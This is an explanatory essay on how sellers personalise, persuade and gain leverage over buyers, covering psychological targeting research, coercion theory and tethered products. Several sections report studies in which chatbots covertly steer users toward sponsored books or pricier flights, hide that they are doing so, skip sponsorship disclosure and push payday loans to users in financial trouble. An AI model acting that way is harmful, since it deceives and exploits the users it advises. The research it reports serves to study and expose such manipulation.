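Some of the best-known research on inferring personality used the pages people liked on Facebook. According to Stanford's business school, software given only 10 of a person's likes could judge their personality more accurately than their coworkers could, and with 70 it did better than their close friends. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* reports that 300 likes are enough to beat a spouse.

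These comparisons sound more impressive than they are. The 2015 study by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell that made them measured accuracy against people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, which friends aren't very good at predicting. The software's guesses had a correlation of about 0.56 with those answers, where 1 would be a perfect match, and friends' guesses had a correlation of 0.49.

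Conversation gives software more information about a person. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that wrote a profile of each user's demographics, interests and personality from no more than 30 minutes of chat. The users had asked for help with ordinary tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter.

A shop can profit from predictions that are mostly wrong. Suppose the train shop's software picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 buyers as likely collectors, but is wrong about 800 of them and misses half of the future collectors. The 200 who do become collectors bring in £57,000 and the 800 mistakes cost £7,200, so the shop gains £49,800, far more than it made by showing wagons to everyone.

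### Matching an advertisement to a personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, tested whether people respond more to advertisements that suit their personality, using three Facebook campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the team selected people who had liked pages that tend to appeal to certain personalities, such as extraverts or introverts. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, some women saw a lively advertisement and others a quiet one. Across the campaigns, advertisements that matched people's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

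These are relative increases. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women. A retailer would be glad to raise that rate by half, but almost everyone who saw a well-matched advertisement still did not buy.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, doubted that the matching had caused the increase. From the audience an advertiser chooses, Facebook's software selects the people it predicts are most likely to respond to each advertisement, rather than a random group. *The A-B Test Deception* describes the same weakness in advertising experiments on platforms generally.

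Comparing two advertisements by their sales rates can mislead if different audiences saw them. Suppose keen shoppers buy 1% of the time and everyone else 0.1%, and the two advertisements are equally persuasive. If the software happens to show the first to an audience with 20% keen shoppers and the second to one with 10%, their sales rates will be 0.28% and 0.19%. The first will look 47% better solely because of who saw it.

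In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original team accepted that such algorithms can in general distort field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The team has a point, because a general advantage for one advertisement would not make each one do better with the audience it was designed for. Facebook's software would have had to find keener buyers for the lively advertisement among extraverts and for the quiet one among introverts. That is possible, since the software is built to find the right people for each advertisement. The campaigns are decent evidence that matching sells more on a platform like Facebook, but they leave some doubt about how much the wording and pictures contributed.

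### How much personal data adds to an argument

Writing a different message for every customer used to be too much work, but language models have made it easy. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, the personalised messages had more influence than non-personalised ones.

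Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had GPT-4 debate people online. When it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, its odds of moving that person towards its side were about 1.8 times those of a human debater. Without those facts, its advantage over humans was small and statistically uncertain.

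Larger experiments have found smaller effects from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 false facts about some of its readers as a control. If fitting a message to its reader matters, messages based on true facts should work better than messages based on false ones or on none. GPT-4's messages did persuade people, but on average those fitted to the reader did no better than a single good message for everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues then tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's views. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its replies with information, made much more difference.

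Nearly all of this research is about politics, where fitting a message means choosing arguments and a tone. A shop can also fit the product. Knowing about a customer's wide feet and bad knee, unlike knowing that she is an extravert, helps a shop offer her shoes that suit her, and she will probably be grateful. The experiments on political messages are therefore little guide to how well personal data helps a shop find what someone wants, but they do suggest that a pitch tuned to someone's psychology is less powerful than people commonly believe.

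When matching a message to a person makes it more persuasive, that advantage can remain even after the person is warned about the matching. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, gave people pop-up warnings about political advertisements that matched their personality. In three studies, the matched advertisements were still more persuasive than mismatched ones despite the warnings.

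### Choosing the moment

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) studied the timing of rewards in a simple game. On each turn, the player clicks one of two squares and gets either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before the click, software secretly sets whether each square will pay out on that turn. It must assign 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so neither pays more overall. The software is designed to make the player click one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

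Training the software on real players would have taken far too long, so the researchers used records of 484 people who had played without an adversary to train a neural network to imitate their choices. A second program, the adversary, then practised against this network by reinforcement learning, earning a reward whenever the network chose the target. Finally, the adversary played 157 new people, using the network to track each player's choices and predict the next one. These players clicked the target on 70% of turns, although the same number of rewards was available on each square.

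The adversary did this by making sure that players saw the target's rewards and missed the other square's. In simulated games, it typically put a few rewards on the target early on, until the player had settled there, and then used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to click it. Some players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square on the turn they went back.

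The adversary did much better when it had trained on the kind of opponent it faced. Against the imitation of human players, an adversary trained on that imitation succeeded on 76% of turns, compared with 58% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm. This shows the value of a good model of people in general, but not how much tracking each individual player added.

In a second game, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The software had no information about the individual player and controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. It put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

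In the third game, which was about trust, players could invest money with the software, which received three times the amount and determined how much to repay. One version, designed to earn as much as possible over ten rounds, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version used the same technique but was designed to equalize earnings, and it narrowed the gap between its earnings and the players'.

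The experiment was very different from shopping. The squares were identical, so the players had no reason to prefer one, and the figure of 70% doesn't measure how easily software can override a preference. The players also couldn't read reviews or go to another shop. The adversary controlled the rewards themselves, whereas a shop can't control the quality of a rival's products. It also isn't clear that the players lost anything. Someone who clicked at random would expect 25 smiley faces, the same number as someone who collected all of the target's rewards and none of the other square's.

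A large shop could use the same method, since it has records of far more than 484 people and decides when each of them sees a discount. It could let a customer notice a favoured brand's bargains and miss a rival's, without lying about either. But the games don't show how well this would work on someone who needs a kettle and has an evening to compare prices.

### Wanting without liking

A cue can also make people want something more without making them enjoy it more. Since the early 1990s, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. They could study liking in rats because rats, much like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger that scientists had long linked with pleasure, would not feed themselves, but they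 still licked their lips at the taste of sugar.

Extra dopamine had the opposite effect. In an experiment that Cindy Wyvell and Berridge published in 2000, rats had learned to associate a cue with sugar. After an injection of amphetamine into one part of the brain, the cue made them work much harder for sugar than before, but they showed no more sign of liking its taste.

Berridge and Robinson call this kind of wanting incentive salience. It is the pull of a cue, and it can grow without any change in how much someone expects to enjoy the reward. They developed the idea to explain addiction, in which people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Some patients taking dopamine-stimulating drugs for Parkinson's disease develop compulsive gambling or shopping, which suggests that wanting can exceed liking in people too.

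A phone notification, or a photograph of the one wagon missing from a set, might act as a cue of this sort. If it does, it makes the purchase more likely without making the wagon more enjoyable to own. A want that came purely from cues, unlike the opera lover's, would lead someone to crave and pay for something without enjoying it. A recommender trained on clicks would use such cues whenever they got clicks. The shop could check for this problem by asking customers, a few weeks after delivery, how much they were enjoying their purchases.

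How far this applies to ordinary shopping is conjecture. The clearest experiments used rats and drugs, and a notification is a much weaker stimulus than amphetamine. Strong desire isn't itself a sign of the problem, since many collectors badly want a wagon and then love having it.

### A bookseller with a hidden goal

Software can now persuade customers about as well as a human shop assistant can. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models matched humans at changing people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. Customers know that a shop assistant works for the shop, but they may think of a chatbot as a neutral adviser.

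Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when the adviser has a hidden goal. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot searched the catalogue for books that matched the person's request and showed them five at a time.

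The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. The shop promoted those books differently to each of five groups of participants. After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

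| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | 38% | −5.2 points |
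| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38% | about −5 points |

A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting those books first made little difference on the search page or in the chat, and the difference between the search page and the chat was too small to be statistically reliable. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a larger effect, moving about a third of all participants from an ordinary book to a sponsored one compared with the neutral chatbot. The five models were about equally persuasive.

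A warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could easily be chance. Hiding the intention lowered it more, to 40.7%, but only 15% of people in that group reported noticing any bias. A seller who hides the intention loses some sales but still sells much more than one who relies on placement.

The chatbots usually praised the sponsored books and often linked them to what the reader had said they liked. They also undersold the other books. In the group with plain instructions to persuade, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and the chatbots often gave the others a flat summary or a warning.

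Salvi and colleagues estimated how strongly each tactic was linked to success. Warnings about the other books had the strongest link, at about 21 points if a chatbot applied them to all of those books and none of the sponsored ones. Flat descriptions of the alternatives came next at 19 points, then personalisation at 12. Personalisation was the only form of praise with a statistically reliable link. These figures are associations, because the models chose their own tactics. For example, a reader who talked a lot about her tastes may have given the chatbot more to personalise with and also been easier to persuade.

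### A redirected want or a new one

The participants had all come to pick a book. The chatbot found five that suited their request and talked them into one. This is good evidence that a chatbot can redirect a want, which is different from making someone want a book when they had planned to spend the evening on something else.

The offer of a dollar is the experiment's closest measure of how much people wanted their books. In every group, more than 60% of people took the dollar in place of a book that would typically have cost them about seven. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction", because people in the persuasion groups kept their books at least as often as people in the other groups. The equal rates show that a redirected want was about as strong as an ordinary one, but neither was strong, since most people gave up their books for a dollar.

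If the chatbots had created a new desire to read, more of the people they persuaded should have kept their books instead of taking the dollar. The researchers predicted that chatbot users would do this more often than search users, but found no reliable difference. The plain persuasion group kept its books 4.6 percentage points more often than the search group, and the margin of error doesn't rule out a real increase of that size. But once people knew which books were sponsored, the gap almost vanished, with about 32% of each group keeping the book.

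After the truth came out, the share of people keeping the book fell by about five points from 38%, so in net terms about one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. Some probably did so out of annoyance, since the group that had seen warnings and labels all along reacted just as strongly when it heard the experiment described, even though it had already been told about the promotion.

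Being redirected does the reader little harm if the five books are equally good and cost the same, but it does more if the sponsored book is worse or costs more. A redirected choice could also start a new want. On MovieLens, watching a film changed what people expected of similar films, and a reader who tries a sponsored fantasy novel may end up buying the whole series. The book experiment lasted one session, which is too short to measure how often that happens.

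The experiment may understate what a real seller could do, because books were sponsored at random and the chatbot often had to promote one that wasn't the best match for the reader. A seller could choose which product to push to whom. But people who get a free book have little reason to be careful, and they may argue back more when spending their own money.

### Spending more after asking for advice

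An experiment with real money found a smaller effect. Zac and Gal, writing for ProMarket, describe giving 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep the change. One group used ordinary search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget. All the chatbot groups spent more than the search group, and the group using the steering version spent over a euro more on average.

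The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings, which Zac and Gal take as a sign that people paid more for the same quality. Star ratings are a rough measure, though, since a black T-shirt that fits its owner better may have the same rating as one that doesn't. The ordinary chatbots raised spending even though nobody had told them to. They tended to recommend well-known brands, which cost more than the best sellers that Amazon's own search favours.

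The chatbot users in this experiment reported less trust than the search users and found the task harder. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow a chatbot because they trust it. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, found something similar when 360 people talked about a charity with chatbots that had different personalities. Overall, personality made no difference to donation decisions, but people who talked to pessimistic chatbots trusted them less and tended to give more. People may act on a recommendation simply because it is the one they are shown.

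In the study by Tang and colleagues, 179 people used either an ordinary chatbot or one that inserted advertisements for relevant products into its answers. Most people who got the advertisements noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant thought a mention of Marvel was relevant to the story the chatbot was helping to write. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers from the chatbot without advertisements. When there was a "Sponsored" link, about half of the people missed it, and only a handful clicked on it.

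Participants called the chatbot manipulative and intrusive once they learned what it was doing. Each group had only about 30 people and nobody bought anything, so the study is better evidence of how easily people mistake advertising for help than of how much that advertising sells.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants could move people towards choices that would leave them worse off. They gave 233 people scenarios about money, such as a purchase, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel. In the money scenarios, 36% of the people who talked to a neutral assistant moved towards a harmful option, compared with 62% of those whose assistant had a covert goal. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 13% and 42%. A third assistant, which had the covert goal and a set of psychological tactics, was no more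 effective than the one with the goal alone. In Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, using more tactics also didn't reliably lead to more success. The goal an operator gives a shopping assistant therefore seems to be a better guide to whether it is safe than the assistant's style.

### Sponsors in the chat window

Advertising in chatbots is now an ordinary business. Microsoft's Bing Chat was an early example. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google put advertisements into its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and added eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began a trial in ChatGPT in January 2026, which reportedly reached a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks. By November 2026 researchers were also studying advertisements aimed at AI agents. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures those that reach agents through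 the servers that supply their tools.

When OpenAI announced the trial, it said that advertisements would be separate from ChatGPT's answers and would not influence them. Such advertisements are closer to what the placement groups saw in the book experiment, which had little effect, than to what the persuasion groups saw. The worrying results come from chatbots whose operator tells them to favour a sponsor in the advice itself.

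In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models go along with such an operator. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site and suggested, without insisting, that the models favour certain airlines. Each customer had two options, and the sponsored one was about twice as expensive. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. All of these models had successors by the end of 2026, so the wide variation among models from the same year is more important now than the percentages.

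The models also fitted their advice to the customer's apparent wealth without being asked. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This could be considerate, since the extra cost hurts a rich traveller less, but a seller who wanted to charge each customer as much as they could bear would do the same. When a customer had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time.

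In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight and the model could interrupt with a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stops, so a check for false claims would have passed every conversation. But when models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time.

Telling a model whose interests to serve was an unreliable fix. Most models shifted in the direction of the instruction, but often only part of the way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini tended to recommend the sponsored flight *more* often when told to consider only the customer.

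Customers can get better recommendations by adding a short request to their message, at least for flights. Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten models with freely downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, this time with the customer asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten models and from 53.0% to zero on the other two.

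The study's title credits the table, but the request also told the model to choose by price. A different request, for the cheapest acceptable flight with no mention of a table, lowered the rate to 2.4% on the ten models. So most of the benefit may come from giving the assistant a clear rule. A clear rule is easy to give for someone who wants the cheapest way to Mumbai and much harder for someone who wants a good novel, because the table has no column for how much they will enjoy it. Giving a rule also helps only those customers who suspect that they need one.

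In one case, Maier and colleagues doubted that comparison would help. They told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and had a user describe serious money trouble. The two OpenAI models promoted such a loan in all 200 conversations, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. The user already needed money urgently, so the chatbot only had to name a lender.

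## How a possession becomes leverage

Once a shopper has bought an ordinary kettle, the seller has little power over her. She can ignore the shop's emails and never go back, and the kettle will still work. A seller keeps leverage only if it can still take away something she would hate to lose. Having leverage isn't coercion in itself, since the seller may never use it. If the seller does use it, whether that counts as coercion depends on what the owner could fairly expect in the first place.

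### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Earlier writers had mainly thought of coercion as force and the threat of force, especially by the state. Nozick focused on proposals that work through the victim's choice.

Suppose the model-train shop sells a controller that runs a customer's layout through the shop's server. The shop tells a collector that it will switch the controller off unless she posts a five-star review of its new wagons. On Nozick's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it, the shop coerces her if and only if:

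- The shop aims to keep her from doing something, in this case refusing.
- It communicates a claim to her.
- The claim indicates that if she refuses, the shop will do something that makes refusing less attractive to her than complying.
- She finds the claim credible.
- She doesn't refuse.
- Part of her reason is to make the shut-off less likely.

If she ignores the shop, it has only attempted to coerce her, and if she posts the review because she loves the wagons, it hasn't coerced her either. As Kiener notes in *Coercion*, some later philosophers also count a failed threat as coercion, because they focus more on what the coercer does than on how the victim responds.

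An ordinary sale has nearly the same structure. A customer who refuses to pay a shop £40 for a wagon also faces an unwelcome consequence, because she goes home without it. The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the customer likes less with a baseline, which is how things would normally be without the proposal. Not having a wagon she hasn't paid for is normal, so the shop has made an offer. A dead controller would leave her worse off than the baseline, so the demand for a review is a threat. The Stanford entry notes that either a robber or a pharmaceutical company could say "your money or your life."

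Nozick describes the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to spare him one beating if he does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and it is surely a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the person receiving the proposal prefers.

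Another of Nozick's examples is closer to the train shop. In it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes, a drug dealer says he will stop selling to a regular, addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. Nozick treats this as a threat because the customer normally gets the drug for money alone. The same proposal would be an offer if it came from a dealer who had never supplied the customer. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick's article, objects that the regular dealer has only changed his terms, like a shop that raises the price of bread. According to a companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly argued that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer.

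The objection shows that being used to something isn't enough to make it a fair baseline. But the objection is weaker when the customer has already bought the thing. A baker's customer has no claim on tomorrow's loaf, while the collector paid for her controller two years ago. A higher price for the next wagon is a worse offer, but a demand attached to the controller she already has is harder to describe as a worse offer.

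### When the contract allows the shut-off

The shop might reply that its contract lets it end the service at any time, for any reason. If the contract determines what the shop owes the collector, then ending the service takes away nothing she had a right to, and the shop is only offering to continue it in return for a review.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is the starting point for most later work, would apply two tests. A proposal is a threat if the person making it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which Wertheimer often understands as a violation of their rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The contract bears on what the collector ought to have, but it may not settle the question. Someone who paid full price for a controller arguably ought to have one that works, whatever the small print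 allows.

Kiener describes a way to judge the case without deciding what the shop owes her. Some philosophers hold that a threat to do something permissible is still illegitimate if it is unduly connected to the demand, as in blackmail. Anyone may report a crime to the police, but a person who threatens to do so unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial exerts undue pressure. By this test, the shop may cut off a customer who hasn't paid an agreed monthly fee, just as an electricity company may, but it may not threaten to cut someone off to get a good review.

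Other philosophers think coercion can be legitimate. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, even though the officer is right to do it. On that view, the shop might also be coercing the customer who doesn't pay her fee, but with good reason. The two camps disagree much more about what to call coercion than about how the shop should behave.

A seller may also say that it is only giving a warning. The handout on Nozick explains the difference using an employer who announces that the business will close if the staff vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and plans to close only to penalize the vote. It is a warning if the employer would close anyway and wants the staff to know. Whether it is a threat or a warning is disputed if the employer would close anyway but announces it to influence the vote. Similarly,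 a shop can warn customers that it is retiring an old server because it costs too much to run, but it can't honestly call its message a warning if it keeps the server going for everyone who posts a review.

### Four conditions for leverage

An object gives someone else power over its owner when four things are true:

- The owner values it highly.
- She can't replace it cheaply.
- Someone else controls whether she can go on using it.
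- She believes that they would carry out a threat to stop her.

Several philosophers have proposed parts of this list. Joan McGregor argues that in a market, coercion means exercising superior bargaining power. The weaker party must depend on the stronger one, for example because there is nobody else to deal with, and the stronger party must be able to influence whether the weaker one suffers some serious evil. Joel Feinberg requires the coercer to give some evidence that the threat is credible and to have taken control of the victim's options, so that she can't both refuse and escape the consequence.

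McGregor's examples of a serious evil are the loss of life, health or security, and losing most household objects would be far less serious. Much leverage is too weak to leave anyone without a reasonable choice.

The person with the leverage may also be the reason there are no alternatives. David Zimmerman imagines someone destitute on an island who accepts work for a pittance because the employer prevents anyone from building a boat. The job is better than starving, but Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive because it is worse than what the islander could have had without that interference. A shop that makes its track work only with its own controllers does something slightly similar, although there can be good engineering reasons for it.

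### A figurine worth $300

Suppose a talking figurine costs $20 and its voice runs on the maker's server. A few years later it is worth $300 to its owner, and nobody sells another like it. The maker threatens to switch the figurine off for good unless she complies, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the maker will carry out the threat.

If she weighs only her expected loss, refusing costs her 0.9 × $300 = $270, so she will accept any demand that costs her less than that. If she could buy an equally good replacement for $25, a shut-off would cost her only $25, and her limit would fall to $22.50. In general:

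limit = chance that the maker carries out the threat × loss if it does

where the loss is either what the figurine is worth to her or what a replacement costs, whichever is smaller.

| Owner's situation | Worth to her | Replacement | Chance of shut-off if she refuses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just bought it | $20 | $20 | 90% | $18 |
| Attached to it | $300 | None | 90% | $270 |
| Attached to it, replacement on sale | $300 | $25 | 90% | $22.50 |
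| Attached to it, suspects a bluff | $300 | None | 10% | $30 |
| Twice as attached | $600 | None | 90% | $540 |
| Twice as attached, replacement on sale | $600 | $25 | 90% | $22.50 |

If the figurine has no replacement, the maker can gain power over its owner by strengthening her attachment, because every extra dollar of attachment raises the limit by 90 cents. But if a replacement costs $25, doubling her attachment doesn't raise the limit. A taste for talking figurines in general therefore gives the maker little power over her. She has to want this particular one, perhaps because it has been on her desk for years and calls her by name.

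The figures also depend on the maker leaving the figurine on if she complies. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the maker will switch it off anyway, complying lowers the risk by only 60 percentage points and her limit falls to $180. A maker known for bluffing or breaking its promises has less leverage.

Giving in can invite further demands. Suppose the maker asks for $100 and she pays. If the maker knows how seriously she takes the threat, it can now infer that the figurine is worth at least $111 to her, because otherwise her expected loss from refusing would have been less than $100. Next month it asks again. She can't recover what she has already paid, so paying another $100 still looks better than an expected loss of $270. After ten rounds, she has paid $1,000 to keep something worth $300. If she had expected at least three demands and known she would meet each one, she would have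 done better to refuse the first, because three payments come to $300, which is more than the $270 she expected to lose by refusing. Her refusal might also have helped other owners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coercion becomes less productive when would-be coercers expect their victims to refuse.

### The endowment effect

The rise from $20 to $300 is fictional, but people do seem to value a thing more as soon as they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to a random half of the students in a class and let the class trade. The students with mugs should have liked them no more than the others did, so about half the mugs should have changed hands. In the first experiment, with 44 students, only a fifth as many did. The same students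 had traded tokens with a fixed cash value just as often as theory predicted, so they clearly understood the rules.

In a later experiment, the researchers divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers had a mug and said what prices they would accept for it. Buyers said what they would pay for one. Choosers had no mug and said, for each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. Sellers and choosers faced the same choice, because both would go home with either a mug or cash. The gap between them therefore seems to come mainly from reluctance to give up a possession. When the researchers set the price at random, so that nobody could gain by exaggerating, sellers still wanted $5.75 and buyers offered $2.25.

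Some economists suspected that participants had misunderstood the unusual procedure for stating prices in these experiments. Plott and Zeiler, in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, gave people extensive training and practice first, and the gap for mugs disappeared. But Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to repeat this result. The gap remained even among people who had made no obvious mistakes in the practice rounds.

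The cause of the endowment effect is also in doubt. It is usually attributed to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults and found an endowment effect for lottery tickets, but little sign that it was stronger in people who were more averse to losses. The price someone would pay for a ticket also barely predicted the price they would accept to give it up. If the same is true of figurines, a seller that can predict who will buy one can't necessarily predict who would find it hardest to part with.

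The endowment effect is probably real, but it is too small to explain much of the figurine's value. In the experiment with 77 students, sellers valued their mugs at about 2.3 times as much as choosers did. At that ratio, an owner would value a $20 figurine at about $46. The rest would have to come from years of use, or from someone's efforts to make the owner want it more. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expect the effect when people have bought something to use and can't easily replace it, so it should be most common among the owners who are already easiest to threaten.

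### The hold-up problem

An owner with no sentimental attachment can be vulnerable too. Economists say a "hold-up problem" can arise when an investment is worth much more inside one business relationship than outside it. Suppose the collector buys track and wagons that run only with the shop's controller. Her layout is worth £400 to her while it works, but she could sell it for only £100 if it stopped working. Once she has bought it, the shop can demand almost £300 to keep the controller on, and a rational owner who was certain the shop would carry out its threat would pay.

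Several shops competed for her money before she bought anything, but now only one of them can make her trains run. A better contract would help, but none can cover every change a shop might make over the next ten years.

If she foresees the problem, she may buy a cheap starter set or take up watercolours. The hold-up problem therefore also hurts honest sellers, since customers can't easily tell which shops will exploit them. A shop could win their trust by limiting its own power, for example by selling a controller that works without its server.

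### A harmful deed as payment

In *Needful Things*, Leland Gaunt required his customers to play pranks on their neighbours as well as pay him money. When a buyer does something harmful because the seller demanded it, her fear of exposure can give the seller a second hold over her.

Suppose the figurine's maker asks its owner to post a false story about a neighbour's café. The post takes five minutes, so if she ignores the harm to the neighbour, it costs her far less than her $270 limit. But once she has posted it, she has something to hide. If exposure would cost her $2,000 and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the maker would expose her, she will pay up to $1,000 to prevent it, as well as up to $270 to keep the figurine. The fear of exposure remains even if she stops caring about the figurine or finds a replacement. If she had foreseen this, she would have counted the $1,000 as part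 of the price and refused, so the demand works best on someone who thinks of it as a harmless joke.

She could confess and explain that the maker had threatened her, but the threat may not excuse her. Kiener points out that a threat to someone's windows can't excuse a wrong as serious as killing. Wertheimer's theory includes a similar test of whether the victim was entitled to give in. Someone might be entitled to damage a car to save their own arm, but not to kill somebody to save their flowers. A false story about a café is much less serious than a killing, but the loss of a figurine is still a weak excuse, so the owner has good reason to fear what people will think.

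Judging people harshly for giving in to coercion has mixed effects. If they expect no sympathy, they are more likely to refuse, which makes coercion less worthwhile. But it also makes exposure more frightening for anyone who has already given in. Leniency towards people who come forward early would reduce that fear without excusing those who keep quiet.

The maker also takes a risk, because exposing the owner could reveal who asked for the story. This makes the threat less believable, unless the maker can hide its part or has little reputation to lose.

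### Consent, competition and reputation

Consent counts for a lot when the terms are clear and the customer could have expected the demand. Someone who rents a controller for £2 a month can hardly complain if it stops working when she stops paying. The figurine's owner also bought it freely and could have read the terms, but she agreed to give the maker power over a $20 object when the most it could have got out of her was $18. If the maker then strengthened her attachment, her original consent is a poor defence of the $270 it can demand now. Agreeing that a company may end a service also isn't agreeing to do whatever it asks to keep the service going.

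Competition is a better defence. If a rival sells an equally good figurine for $25, the maker can demand very little, and for kettles and most other household goods this is probably enough to protect owners. Competition protects them less when a product has no equivalent, or when leaving one seller means replacing everything that works with its product. Rivals could also compete before the sale by guaranteeing that their products will keep working, but buyers will pay extra for such a guarantee only if they expect to become attached.

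Repeated threats could also damage a seller's trade. The train shop has 400 collectors who each spend £10 a week, or £520 a year. If it threatened 20 of them and got £200 from each, it would make £4,000. But if news of the threats drove away eight collectors for a year, it would lose £4,160. Open threats are therefore bad business for an established shop that depends on its reputation. A company that is about to close has less to lose, as does a seller like Gaunt, who never planned to stay in Castle Rock. The shop also risks less when its victims keep quiet, and a customer who has done something shameful to keep her trains running has a strong reason not to tell anyone.

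## Remote control over goods already bought

The train shop could threaten its collector because her controller ran through its server. A product that still depends on its seller's software or servers after the sale is called "tethered". In *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (Case Western Reserve University, 2020), the law professor Aaron Perzanowski describes tethering as a deliberate business strategy and gives Amazon's and Google's smart speakers as common examples. Companies have also put remote switches in cars, phones and solar lamps. Most of the good evidence on how these switches affect people comes from lenders, who use them to collect debts.

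### What the seller keeps

A tethered product runs the maker's software and regularly contacts the maker's servers, sometimes several times a day even when nobody is using it. The buyer owns the object but only licenses the software. *Regulation through "bricking"* (Tusikov, 2019) examined some of these licences. Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, kept the right to cut off a customer's access to its service at any time, without notice and at its sole discretion. Nest, which makes smart home devices, installed updates automatically, and customers who didn't want them had to stop using the product.

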